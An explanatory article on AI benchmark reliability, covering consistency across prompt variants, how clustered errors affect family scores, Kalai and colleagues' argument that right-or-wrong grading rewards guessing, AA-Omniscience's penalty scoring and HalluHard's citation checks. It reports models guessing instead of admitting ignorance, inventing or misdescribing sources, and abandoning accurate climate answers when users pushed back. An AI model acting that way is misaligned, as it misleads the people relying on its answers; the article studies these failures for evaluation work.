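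The 7.6 points that Astra lost correspond to about ten of the 136 families. With so few families, a score near 92% has a margin of error of roughly four or five points either way. The researchers calculate their margins by resampling whole families, because four variants of one task are not independent evidence.

Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of the wrong answers and miscounted objects in another 23%. The high share of visual errors is partly explained by the fact that 58% of the prompts contain a picture. But even if every other error came from a text-only prompt, prompts with a picture would still have produced wrong answers at about twice the rate of those without. Longer reasoning reduced visual errors much less than errors on text and symbols. A likely explanation is that a model reasons from what it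 has already read off the picture, so if it misreads the color of a letter, further reasoning doesn't correct the mistake. A model used only for text should therefore fail less often than the overall scores suggest.

### The claim that robustness follows mastery

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (February 2026), Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, an IBM-led team, argued that consistency needs little separate attention. In their view, a model that has mastered a task will answer consistently however people present the task, so robustness should improve by itself as accuracy does.

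The researchers tested nine open models on 100 items from each of six datasets. The easiest were IMDB, where the model decides whether a film review is positive or negative, and BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage. The others were MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and RewardBench, a test of how well a model judges responses. They ran each item in 24 configurations, paraphrasing it, changing which solved examples the prompt included or how many, varying the temperature, or adding noise such as a random string. This produced about 130,000 answers.

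An item counts as robust if all 24 answers agree, even if all 24 are wrong.

Across all models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness, and robustness rose by 1.05 points for each additional point of accuracy. No type of change to the prompt stood out as especially harmful. The team found a similar pattern in ToRR, its earlier benchmark of questions about tables, where the correlation between accuracy and robustness was 0.91. The ToRR results also suggest that a model can be consistently wrong. On a difficult set of financial questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an accuracy of 43% and a robustness of 56%. ToRR's measure differs in some details, but if it counts agreement in the same way, the model gave the same wrong answer every time to at least 13% of the questions.

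Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that "explicit efforts to measure robustness may deserve reduced emphasis". They advise companies to treat very high accuracy on a task as a sign that a model is ready for it. On this view, the older tests that researchers have abandoned as too easy show which tasks models can already do dependably.

The 92.4% is less helpful for choosing between two good models, because it covers tasks ranging from film reviews, which the models nearly always get right, to graduate-level science, which they often get wrong. Accuracy can predict robustness very well across that range but poorly among models with similar scores. On IMDB, the nine models differed by two points in accuracy (95% to 97%) but by 13 points in robustness (81% to 94%). On BoolQ, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger one was consistent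 on 78% of items and the smaller one on 56%. A buyer who followed the advice and compared only accuracy would have missed that difference.

The team tested no closed models, because of the cost, and used only light changes that keep the meaning. It warns against extending the conclusion to deliberate attacks, changes in meaning or models that use tools.

### What independent errors would produce

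A model can seem inconsistent simply because it sometimes makes mistakes and gets many chances to make one. If it answers correctly 96% of the time, and each answer is independent of the others, the chance of 24 correct answers in a row is

$$0.96^{24} \approx 0.38$$

Under these assumptions, a model with 96% accuracy would be consistent on only about 38% of the film reviews. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculated this baseline for each model from its accuracy and got 33% to 54%. The observed consistency of 81% to 94% is far higher, and they take this as evidence that it is real.

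However, the baseline is easy to beat because it treats every item as equally hard. Suppose a model always judges 96 of 100 reviews correctly and always misjudges the other four, perhaps because they are sarcastic. Its accuracy is 96% and its consistency is 100%. A result above the baseline shows only that the model tends to make errors on the same items, as happened in τ-bench.

The same calculation puts the new exam in a different light. Family pass^4 has a 4 in its name, which suggests four answers, and four independent answers at 97% accuracy would all be correct 89% of the time. Compared with that figure, the observed 85.8% looks slightly worse than chance. But a family requires 16 correct answers:

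$$0.97^{16} \approx 0.61$$

If errors were independent, the family score would therefore be about 61% and the gap about 39 points. The actual gap for the top five models averages 14 points. Astra, with an accuracy of 97.8%, would have a family score of 70% if its errors were independent, but its actual score is 92.4%. The leading models are thus more consistent than they would be if their errors fell at random.

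At 97% accuracy, a model makes an average of 0.48 errors per family of 16 answers. If no family had more than one error, 48% of families would contain an error and the family score would be 52%. If every answer in the affected families were wrong, the score would be 97%. The observed score is 85.8%, so about 14% of families contain all the errors, with an average of 3.4 wrong answers each. If errors were independent, families with any errors would have an average of 1.2.

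A hypothetical model closely reproduces these results. It never makes a mistake in 85% of the families, and in the other 15% it gets each answer wrong with a probability of 20%.

| | Errors spread evenly | Errors only in 15% of families | Top five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a single attempt | 97% | 97% | 96% to 98% |
| Families with all 16 answers correct | 61% | 85% | 85.8% |
| Wrong answers in a family that has any | 1.2 | 3.3 | about 3.4 |

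The family score does not show how errors are spread across variants. A family with three or four wrong answers may have one variant that the model nearly always gets wrong, or four that it sometimes gets wrong.

Kelly and colleagues write that high single-attempt accuracy "masks substantial reliability deficits". It's true that 97% accuracy on single answers doesn't reveal that a model fails one family in seven. But if the errors were random, a model with that accuracy would fail many more families. The errors are instead concentrated in a few kinds of task, which the accuracy figure doesn't show.

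The two teams report similar results but draw different conclusions. On film reviews, models with 95% to 97% accuracy were consistent on 81% to 94% of the items over 24 answers. On the new exam, models with 96% to 98% accuracy solved 80.5% to 92.4% of the families over 16 answers. The tasks, models and measures differ, so the similarity may be partly luck. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues regard figures in this range as a sign that models are ready for use, while Kelly and colleagues regard them as a reason for caution. They disagree mainly about how much inconsistency is acceptable, which depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

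### Questions that had already made a model fail

The exam's error rate doesn't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general, because every seed had already caused at least one error. Suppose, for example, that the researchers write 1,000 tasks, and each of the five models in the selection panel has a 99.9% chance of answering correctly on 900 of them and a 97% chance on the other 100. Overall, 0.4% of answers are wrong. Each task gets 20 attempts, four from each model, and is kept only if at least one attempt fails. On average, about 18 of the 900 reliable tasks and 46 of the other 100 remain. If the models attempt these 64 tasks again, 2.2% of their answers will be wrong on average, more than five times the original rate.

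The effect on the published scores is probably smaller, because the rule applied to the seeds and three quarters of the prompts are variants of them. The leading models are also newer than the panel, which the researchers used in May and June 2026, and presumably no longer have some of its weaknesses.

Selection may also have influenced the ranking. The panel had two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share weaknesses with older ones from the same company, the exam covers more of Google's and Anthropic's weaknesses than of OpenAI's. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had the two highest single-attempt scores, though they may simply be better at these tasks. Testing all the models on seeds selected without using any model would show how much the panel affected the ranking.

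The selection favoured people because the final set contains only seeds that at least three of the four human raters got right. The raters still averaged 90.8%, below the top models' 96% to 98%. A person with 90.8% accuracy and independent errors would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time, not much better than the weakest model's 18.6%. People's errors surely cluster too, so their real score on whole families would be higher than 21%, but an average of 90.8% on single answers is no reason to assume that they would solve every family.

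The filter also limits what the exam can show about the IBM-led team's claim. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues call a task easy if the model almost always gets it right, whereas Kelly and colleagues call it easy if people find it easy. Kelly and colleagues also deliberately removed tasks that all five panel models had answered correctly in every attempt. Because the exam leaves out most of the tasks that models have mastered, it can't easily refute a claim about them. It does refute a looser version of the claim, that a model that can do advanced mathematics must have mastered counting mugs.

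Future versions are likely to keep this bias. Google is running a public competition until 15 December for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, with $50,000 worth of merchandise as prizes. These questions will keep the exam difficult, but a low score on a later version won't mean that models have become less reliable in ordinary use.

### Relying on a model that is right 97% of the time

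Suppose a shop's chatbot handles 100 kinds of easy question with an average accuracy of 97%, and its errors cluster as in the invented model above. It answers 85 kinds correctly every time. On the other 15, it gives one customer in five a wrong answer, far above its average error rate of 3%. The shop can leave the question about returning shoes to the chatbot if it is among the 85, but the average doesn't show whether it is.

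Clustering also makes asking again less useful. If errors were independent, asking three times and taking the majority answer would reduce the error rate from 3% to about 0.3%. With clustered errors, the rate would still be about 1.6%, because a model that has just failed a question is likely to fail it again. Changing the wording may help if the model is weak on one variant of the question, but not if it is weak at the skill itself. If the model has trouble reading colours from pictures, it would be better to give it the same information as text.

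Rojas warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step jobs, because small error rates add up. At 97% per step, the chance of finishing without an error falls below half at 23 steps. This calculation is reasonable when the steps are unrelated, because any new step may be a kind the model handles badly. It is too pessimistic when a job repeats one kind of step that the model handles well. Tests of agents (models that carry out multi-step work by themselves) measure the failure rate more directly, by repeating whole jobs.

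The IBM-led team's finding is useful for deciding which tasks to hand over to a model, because models are likely to be consistent on tasks where they score close to 100%. When two models both score around 97%, it is worth measuring their consistency on the task itself, with repeated attempts at several versions of the question.

This takes more attempts than one might expect. If a model has answered $n$ times without an error, the highest error rate $u$ that is still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

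$$(1-u)^n = 0.05$$

For 16 correct answers, $u$ is 17%, so a model could pass a whole family of the exam and still get one answer in six wrong. To show that the error rate is below 1%, the shop would need about 300 correct answers in a row to questions about returns, in the forms its customers use.

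## Penalising wrong guesses: the AA-Omniscience test

Scoring a test by the number of correct answers rewards guessing, because "I don't know" earns no more credit than a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most exams share this flaw and that it is a main reason models still hallucinate. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI. The team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

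### Why a model gains by guessing

Kalai and colleagues give what they call a trivial proof that, under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never a model's best choice, whatever it believes about the correct answer. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allows partial credit on a ten-point scale, but its grading guide suggests that an admission of ignorance could still score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

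Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. On the remaining 30, one abstains and the other guesses, getting one in five right. The model that guesses scores 76% and the one that abstains scores 70%, so a developer choosing by exam score would pick the model that guesses.

### The confidence threshold

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. If the model's chance of being right is $q$, answering earns on average

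$$q \cdot 1 + (1-q)(-L) = q(1+L) - L$$

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if

$$q > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The table applies the rule to a chatbot that is 60% sure of its answer about returning shoes, and to the two models above.

| Penalty $L$ | Answer only if confidence exceeds | Average score for answering at 60% confidence | Cautious model's total | Guessing model's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
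| 0 | 0% | +0.6 | 70 | 76 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 | 70 | 52 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 70 | 4 |

Kalai and colleagues instead choose the threshold first and derive the penalty from it. For a threshold $t$, the penalty is $t/(1-t)$. They pair a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3. Some human exams also penalise wrong answers, including India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

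They also propose stating the threshold in the instructions, because a model can't determine how confident it must be before answering unless it is given the penalty. Evaluators, they argue, should add penalties to the exams that developers already compete on. Otherwise a model that answers "I don't know" when uncertain may score well on one hallucination test but poorly on all the other exams.

### False statements that pretraining produces

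Grading may explain why models keep guessing, but Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of false statements to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. They argue that the model would make errors even if every sentence in that text were true.

Their proof starts from a simpler task, sorting plausible statements into true and false ones. Any language model can do this if one counts a statement as true whenever the model's probability of writing it exceeds a certain level. A model that hardly ever wrote falsehoods would therefore be a good sorter, so where good sorting is impossible, the model must write falsehoods. Let $\text{err}$ be the share of false statements in the model's output, and $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ its error rate when sorting an even mix of true statements from the training text and random false ones. Then

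$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of true and false plausible statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between how often statements above the chosen probability level appear in the model's output and how often they appear in the training text.

No pattern connects a person with their birthday, so if the training text never mentions it, the model can only guess. To estimate how often this happens, the researchers use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the list, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the training statements about birthdays concern a person whose birthday is mentioned only once, then about 20% of birthday questions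 should concern people whose birthday is never mentioned, and a pretrained model should get at least about that share wrong.

The exact lower limit is somewhat weaker. With $N$ training statements and a share $s$ of facts that occur once, the error rate is, with 99% probability, at least

$$s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E|$ is now the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for a birthday. For a perfectly calibrated model with $s$ at 20%, the limit is about 18% with 100 million statements about birthdays, but less than 8% with one million.

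The theorem assumes that each fact is random and unrelated to the others, that there is one way to write it, and that users' questions resemble the training text. Many facts are less arbitrary than a birthday and so easier to guess. A person's name, for instance, may offer a clue to their nationality. The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors, but real text contains falsehoods that the model can copy, which adds to its errors.

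Calibration is the assumption that matters most for chatbots. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, but later training can raise it again. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards preferred answers, and less well calibrated afterwards. The theorem therefore doesn't make hallucination unavoidable in a finished product. Other researchers have called hallucination inevitable, but Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a database of answers and a calculator, which said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Pretraining doesn't produce such a program because it would imitate human text very poorly.

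Some errors are not caused by missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted either two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the company's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and found one. Kalai and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the model being poor at the task. Search engines can supply missing facts, but under right-or-wrong grading, a model still scores better on average by guessing when the search finds nothing.

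The claim about grading is less well supported than the mathematics. Kalai and colleagues report no experiment showing that hallucination fell when a developer changed the grading. Models whose developers compete on the same exams also differ widely in how often they guess, so grading can't be the only cause.

### Four grades and two scores

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models, introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its original set of 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in six fields: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics.

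An automated agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or discarded ambiguous ones. One draft asked which case had dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law, and the final version asks for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Every question has one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number, so the test can't measure how many false claims models add to longer answers. The company also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure they were hard enough.

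The model under test has no search engine or documents. Its instructions tell it to give only the answer, or to admit that it doesn't know or needs more context or tools, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A judge model with a reference answer then assigns one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place:

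- "24.8" is correct.
- "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but not detailed enough.
- "28.0" is incorrect.
- "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, then

$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The net score, which Artificial Analysis first called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. Its penalty $L$ is 1, so answering raises the expected score when confidence is above 50%. The hallucination rate is the share of responses, excluding correct ones, that were wrong.

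Some grading rules are debatable. If a model says it doesn't know but gives two possible names, the judge counts this as not attempted, so a hedged answer never loses points, whether or not it includes the right name. The original instructions were also inconsistent about numbers. An answer of "100.2 million" counted as correct when the reference was 100 million, but "28.1 million" counted as only partially correct when the reference was 28.

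Each model answers the full set once. Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times with a sample of models and found a standard deviation below 0.005 in the net score. If that figure is on a scale from −1 to 1, it equals less than half a point on the published scale, which is small enough for most comparisons.

### Results in November 2025 and December 2026

When the test launched, only three of 36 models gave more correct answers than wrong ones. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied with Grok 4 for the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore answered about 49% of all questions wrongly, for a net score of about −10. The instruction to admit ignorance evidently had little effect on GPT-5, which would be expected if training had taught it to guess. Claude 4.5 Haiku received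 the same instruction and had a hallucination rate of only 26%.

By December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum reasoning setting, had both the top score (67) and the highest accuracy (79%), according to Artificial Analysis' current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, had the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

These scores come from a different set of questions. According to Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1, introduced in October 2026, has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. It warns against comparing the new scores directly with the old ones. Most models score lower on the new set, so easier questions don't explain the rise from 4.8 to 67.

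The original questions give a cleaner comparison. The best net score on them had risen to 44 by the autumn of 2026, when Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra first. This comparison still has two weaknesses. The company chose the questions partly because they were hard for 2025 models, which lowered the scores at launch. It also switched to a new judge model in August 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 40 in June, while its accuracy and hallucination rate in September imply a score of 43.

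Some of the answers behind the Claude Fable scores came from another model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's safety system passed some flagged questions to Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of tasks across all of Artificial Analysis's benchmarks, mostly on scientific questions. The current scores for Fable 5.2 also carry the label "fallback".

### How many of Fable 5.2's answers were wrong

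The net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, so it must have answered about 12% wrongly. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly, which is about 12/21, or 57%. Both published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

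We can check this calculation using the previous version, Claude Fable 5.1, which has a published rate on the old questions. The model's accuracy of 67.2% and net score of 43 imply a rate of 73.8%. The published rate is 72.6% (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and rounding of the net score can account for the difference.

When Fable 5.2 failed to give the correct answer, it usually gave a wrong one. Not all of these wrong answers were guesses in the ordinary sense, because a model can be 95% confident and still be wrong.

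The table also shows wrong answers as a share of all answers that were either correct or wrong. The shares of wrong answers, the last column, and some of the net scores and rates were calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Questions | Correct | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong among correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | 31% | 4.8 | 48% | 46% |
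| GPT-5, high | 2025 | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | 22% | −6 | 26% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2025 | 65% | 22% | 43 | 64% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2025 | 67% | 24% | 43 | 73% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 67 | 57% | 13% |

The hallucination rate is easy to misread, as Claude 4.5 Haiku's results show. The model declined to answer far more often than GPT-5, but it also answered far fewer questions correctly. The answers it did give were wrong about as often as GPT-5's.

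### Why the two measures rank models differently

A perfectly calibrated model can have a terrible hallucination rate. Suppose it is 95% sure of its answers to 80 of 100 questions and 60% sure of the other 20. On average it would get these results:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers all 100 questions | 88 | 12 | 0 | 76 | 100% |
| Abstains on the uncertain 20 | 76 | 4 | 20 | 72 | 17% |

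With a penalty of 1, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, so answering everything earns the higher net score. It also produces the highest possible hallucination rate, because the model then gives a wrong answer to every question it doesn't get right.

Real models have moved in the same direction. Claude Opus 5 gained seven points in net score over Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the shares of correct and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 points, so the net score stayed level while the hallucination rate rose.

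Each model's hallucination rate is also calculated over a different set of questions, those it failed to answer correctly. For Fable 5.2, the most knowledgeable model in the test, these are 21% of the questions. For a weak model, they include many that it can easily recognise as too hard for it. A model that always abstained would have a rate of 0%, and some very small models have low rates. In the current results, LFM3-1.7B, which has under two billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. On the old questions, a model with about one billion parameters had the lowest, 1%.

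Because of this, a model can improve and still get a worse hallucination rate. On 3,000 questions, Fable 5.2's figures correspond to about 2,370 correct answers, 360 wrong ones and 270 that were partially correct or not attempted. If it answered 100 of those 270 correctly and made no new mistakes, its net score would rise from 67 to 70, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 57% to 68%, because the same 360 errors would be divided by 530 questions instead of 630.

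This flaw affects the company's main ranking, the Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks. The index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate (the share of failures in which the model gave no wrong answer) a weight of 5%, and doesn't use the net score. The 100 additional correct answers would therefore lower Fable 5.2's index score by about 0.2 points. The net score avoids this flaw because a correct answer always adds a point and never changes the penalty for a wrong answer to another question.

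### What the penalty should be

A model that abstained on every question would have a net score of 0, which at launch would have put it fourth out of 36. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this, but even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%. With the best score now at 67, abstaining on every question would no longer put a model near the top, but it would still score higher than any model that gives more wrong answers than correct ones.

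Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could halve the penalty to 0.5, which would lower the confidence threshold from 50% to 33%. GPT-5's launch score would rise from about −10 to 14, while a model that always abstained would stay at 0. The smaller penalty would give more weight to useful knowledge but encourage more guessing.

The right penalty depends on how much harm an error does. In its launch announcement, also titled *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis distinguishes factual statements, which a model should never make up, from programming, where an attempt that might fail can still be useful. A programmer can run the code and discard it if it fails, but a patient may act on an invented dose.

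The penalty can also decide which model is better. Suppose a cautious model answers 60% of the questions correctly and 2% wrongly, and abstains on the rest. With a penalty of $L$, it scores $60 - 2L$, while Fable 5.2 scores $79 - 12L$:

| Penalty | Confidence threshold | Fable 5.2 | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 79 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 67 | 58 |
| 3 | 75% | 43 | 54 |
| 9 | 90% | −29 | 42 |

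The cautious model is invented, but Gemini 4 Carbon must be broadly similar. Its hallucination rate is 4% and its net score is below Fable 5.2's top three results (67, 65 and 64), so its accuracy can't be much above 65%.

The lower rows are somewhat unfair to Fable 5.2, because it might abstain more often if it were told that errors carried a larger penalty. AA-Omniscience tells models that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not by how much. A model that responded by answering only when 90% sure would be following the instruction sensibly, but it would lose points under the actual penalty of 1. If the instructions stated a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues propose, evaluators could run the test at several penalties and see whether each model adjusts. A shop could then use the result for the penalty that matches its own costs.

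### Public and private questions

Artificial Analysis publishes a small part of the test so that others can try it, and keeps the rest private to prevent contamination. It released 600 of the 6,000 questions in the original version. For version 1.1, it compared the net scores of 86 models on the public and private questions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, and the models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions.

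This is good evidence that the public questions are a fair sample for estimating a model's overall score. The correlation alone would be weaker evidence, partly because the 86 models differ so much in ability that almost any two sets of factual questions would rank them similarly. The correlation would also be just as high if every model had the same advantage on the public questions, but the average difference of 0.2 points rules out a large advantage of that kind.

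The comparison is weak evidence of how well the test will resist contamination in future. Artificial Analysis made it when version 1.1 launched, after removing the previously published questions, so developers had not had a chance to train on the new public set. If a model later scores much higher on the public questions than on the private ones, that would suggest it had been trained on the public ones.

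Keeping questions private doesn't remove other sources of bias. All the questions are in English, and many come from American and British sources. Because GPT-5 wrote and filtered the original set, the phrasing of the questions may suit OpenAI's models slightly better than others. The overall score is also a poor guide to how a model performs in any one subject. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Jackson and colleagues consider the original public set too small to measure such differences, so a law firm that wants to know how often a model invents legal facts would need many more legal questions than the 600 public questions include.

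## False claims in long conversations and public-information answers

A chatbot's answer often runs to several paragraphs and can contain many false claims, which AA-Omniscience doesn't measure. Short factual questions have also become easy for models that can search the web. With reasoning and search, GPT-5 answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) cite that figure in *HalluHard* as a reason to test long answers instead. On their benchmark, the best combination of model and web search still had a hallucination rate of about 30%.

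### Conversations that require sources

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question is whether a court may hear testimony that the accused, the night before the crime, spoke of leaving for a city 1,000 miles away. GPT-5-mini wrote the research and medical questions from papers and guidelines old enough for the models to have seen them in training. Half of the papers have over 1,000 citations, and the other half have 5 to 30.

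After each answer, a second model plays the user, reads the conversation so far and writes a follow-up question. Each conversation has three turns. Outside programming, every question comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations per subject in law, research and medicine, and checked five randomly chosen claims from each response. The checking has four steps:

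1. An extraction model lists the claims that name a source and state something about its content. It skips sources that the response merely mentions, and sentences that express uncertainty.
2. A planning model searches the web, five results at a time, and decides after each search whether it has enough evidence. It can search up to five times, and each time it can open a few results in full, usually up to two web pages and one PDF.
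3. Software cuts these texts into blocks and keeps the ones most relevant to the claim, about 1,500 words in total.
4. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, decides whether the source exists as the response describes it, and whether the text supports everything the claim attributes to it. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. If the judge can't decide, a model that does its own web searches takes over.

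The second check catches errors that a quick look at the reference would miss. In one example, a response cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA and describes the test as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but the test's questions were chosen because their answers should not change over time.

Programs rarely cite sources, so for the programming questions a judge model checks the whole response for packages, installation commands or functions that do not exist. If it finds even one, the whole response counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate for programming is therefore a share of responses, while for the other subjects it is a share of claims. Neither is comparable with the hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience, which leaves correct answers out of the calculation.

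### Results with and without web search

The table shows hallucination rates in per cent, averaged over the three turns.

| Model | Average | Law | Medicine | Research | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 38.2 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 15.8 |
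| GPT-5-nano | 85.1 | 77.3 | 95.3 | 96.9 | 71.0 |

Search halved Claude's average rate of false claims, with most of the improvement in research and medicine. It seems to have made GPT-5.2 slightly worse in law and Claude slightly worse in programming, but those differences may be due to chance. When Fan and colleagues ran the open model GLM-4.7 at three temperatures, its rate in law varied between 64.6% and 69.4% with no clear pattern.

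The rates without search include correct explanations with wrong references, so they do not mean that 84% of what Claude writes about research is false. The instructions require exact citations, which a model without search has to recall from memory, but people who ask a chatbot how a statistical method works seldom require a citation after every sentence.

That excuse is weaker when models can search, and a 30% error rate per claim is still high for anyone who needs a whole answer to be sound. If errors were independent, only 17% of responses with five cited claims would have all five supported. Errors probably cluster in some responses, so the real share is likely higher. The models tested all date from the second half of 2025, and newer ones may do better. In the test, larger and newer models generally had lower error rates than others from the same company.

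### Missing sources and unsupported claims

A reader can catch an invented source by looking it up, but they have to read a real source to see whether it supports the claim. Fan and colleagues report how often answers to research questions cited invented sources. Subtracting that figure from the total failure rate gives the share of claims that cited a real source but misrepresented its content.

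| Model | Source missing or wrongly described | Real source, unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references from both models. It also halved the share of unsupported claims for Claude but barely changed it for GPT-5.2. However, GPT-5.2 cited many more real sources with search, and among its claims with a real source, the unsupported share fell from about two thirds to about half.

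Claude also cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, many of which exist mainly as PDFs that the models could not open from the links they found. Fan and colleagues think this difference explains much of the gap. If so, Claude's rate was lower partly because it cited more pages that it could read. A researcher might still prefer a citation to the original paper.

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some obscure but real and others made up. The models abstained more often when the item was invented and gave false answers more often when it was real. The *HalluHard* website suggests that this happens because a model has seen traces of an obscure paper, so the question seems answerable and the model fills in the missing details with likely ones. A test that uses only invented items would therefore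 make models look more cautious than they are.

### Later turns and longer answers

In law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate rose from turn to turn. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, since each new answer takes the whole conversation as input. Between about 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer to a research question reappeared later, from 10 of 256 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 34 of 166 for GPT-5.2 without reasoning.

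Repeated references are evidence of this effect, but for most models they are too rare to explain much of the rise. The follow-up questions may also be harder. In the legal conversations, the model playing the user had instructions to be "specific and focused on legal precedents", and answering specific questions requires more obscure facts. In programming, where conversations narrowed from a whole project to one faulty function, the rate fell. Asking the same follow-up questions in fresh conversations would separate the effect of the earlier conversation from the difficulty of the questions.

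A real user may also argue, which the simulated user had no instruction to do. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) describes research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which every model abandoned accurate climate answers after users pushed back. A test that scored only the first answers would have missed these reversals.

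More reasoning did not reliably reduce hallucination. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at every setting, but the model wrote more at higher effort. Its claims available for checking rose from 1,184 at low effort to 1,454 at high effort, so its hallucinated claims rose from about 550 to about 650 even though the rate per claim fell slightly.

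### How far to trust the automated checks

All these figures depend on the judge model. To test it, two postgraduate students independently extracted and graded about 120 claims from ten research responses. The automated extraction step missed none of the claims that the students had found and added only one that it should have left out. The table shows how often different graders agreed, with the automated graders compared against the students' consensus.

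| Graders compared | Source exists as described | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The two students | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge and the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search and the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

SAFE is an older checker that reads only the snippets on a page of search results. In half of the cases where HalluHard's judge was right about whether a claim was supported and SAFE was wrong, SAFE had too little text to judge the claim.

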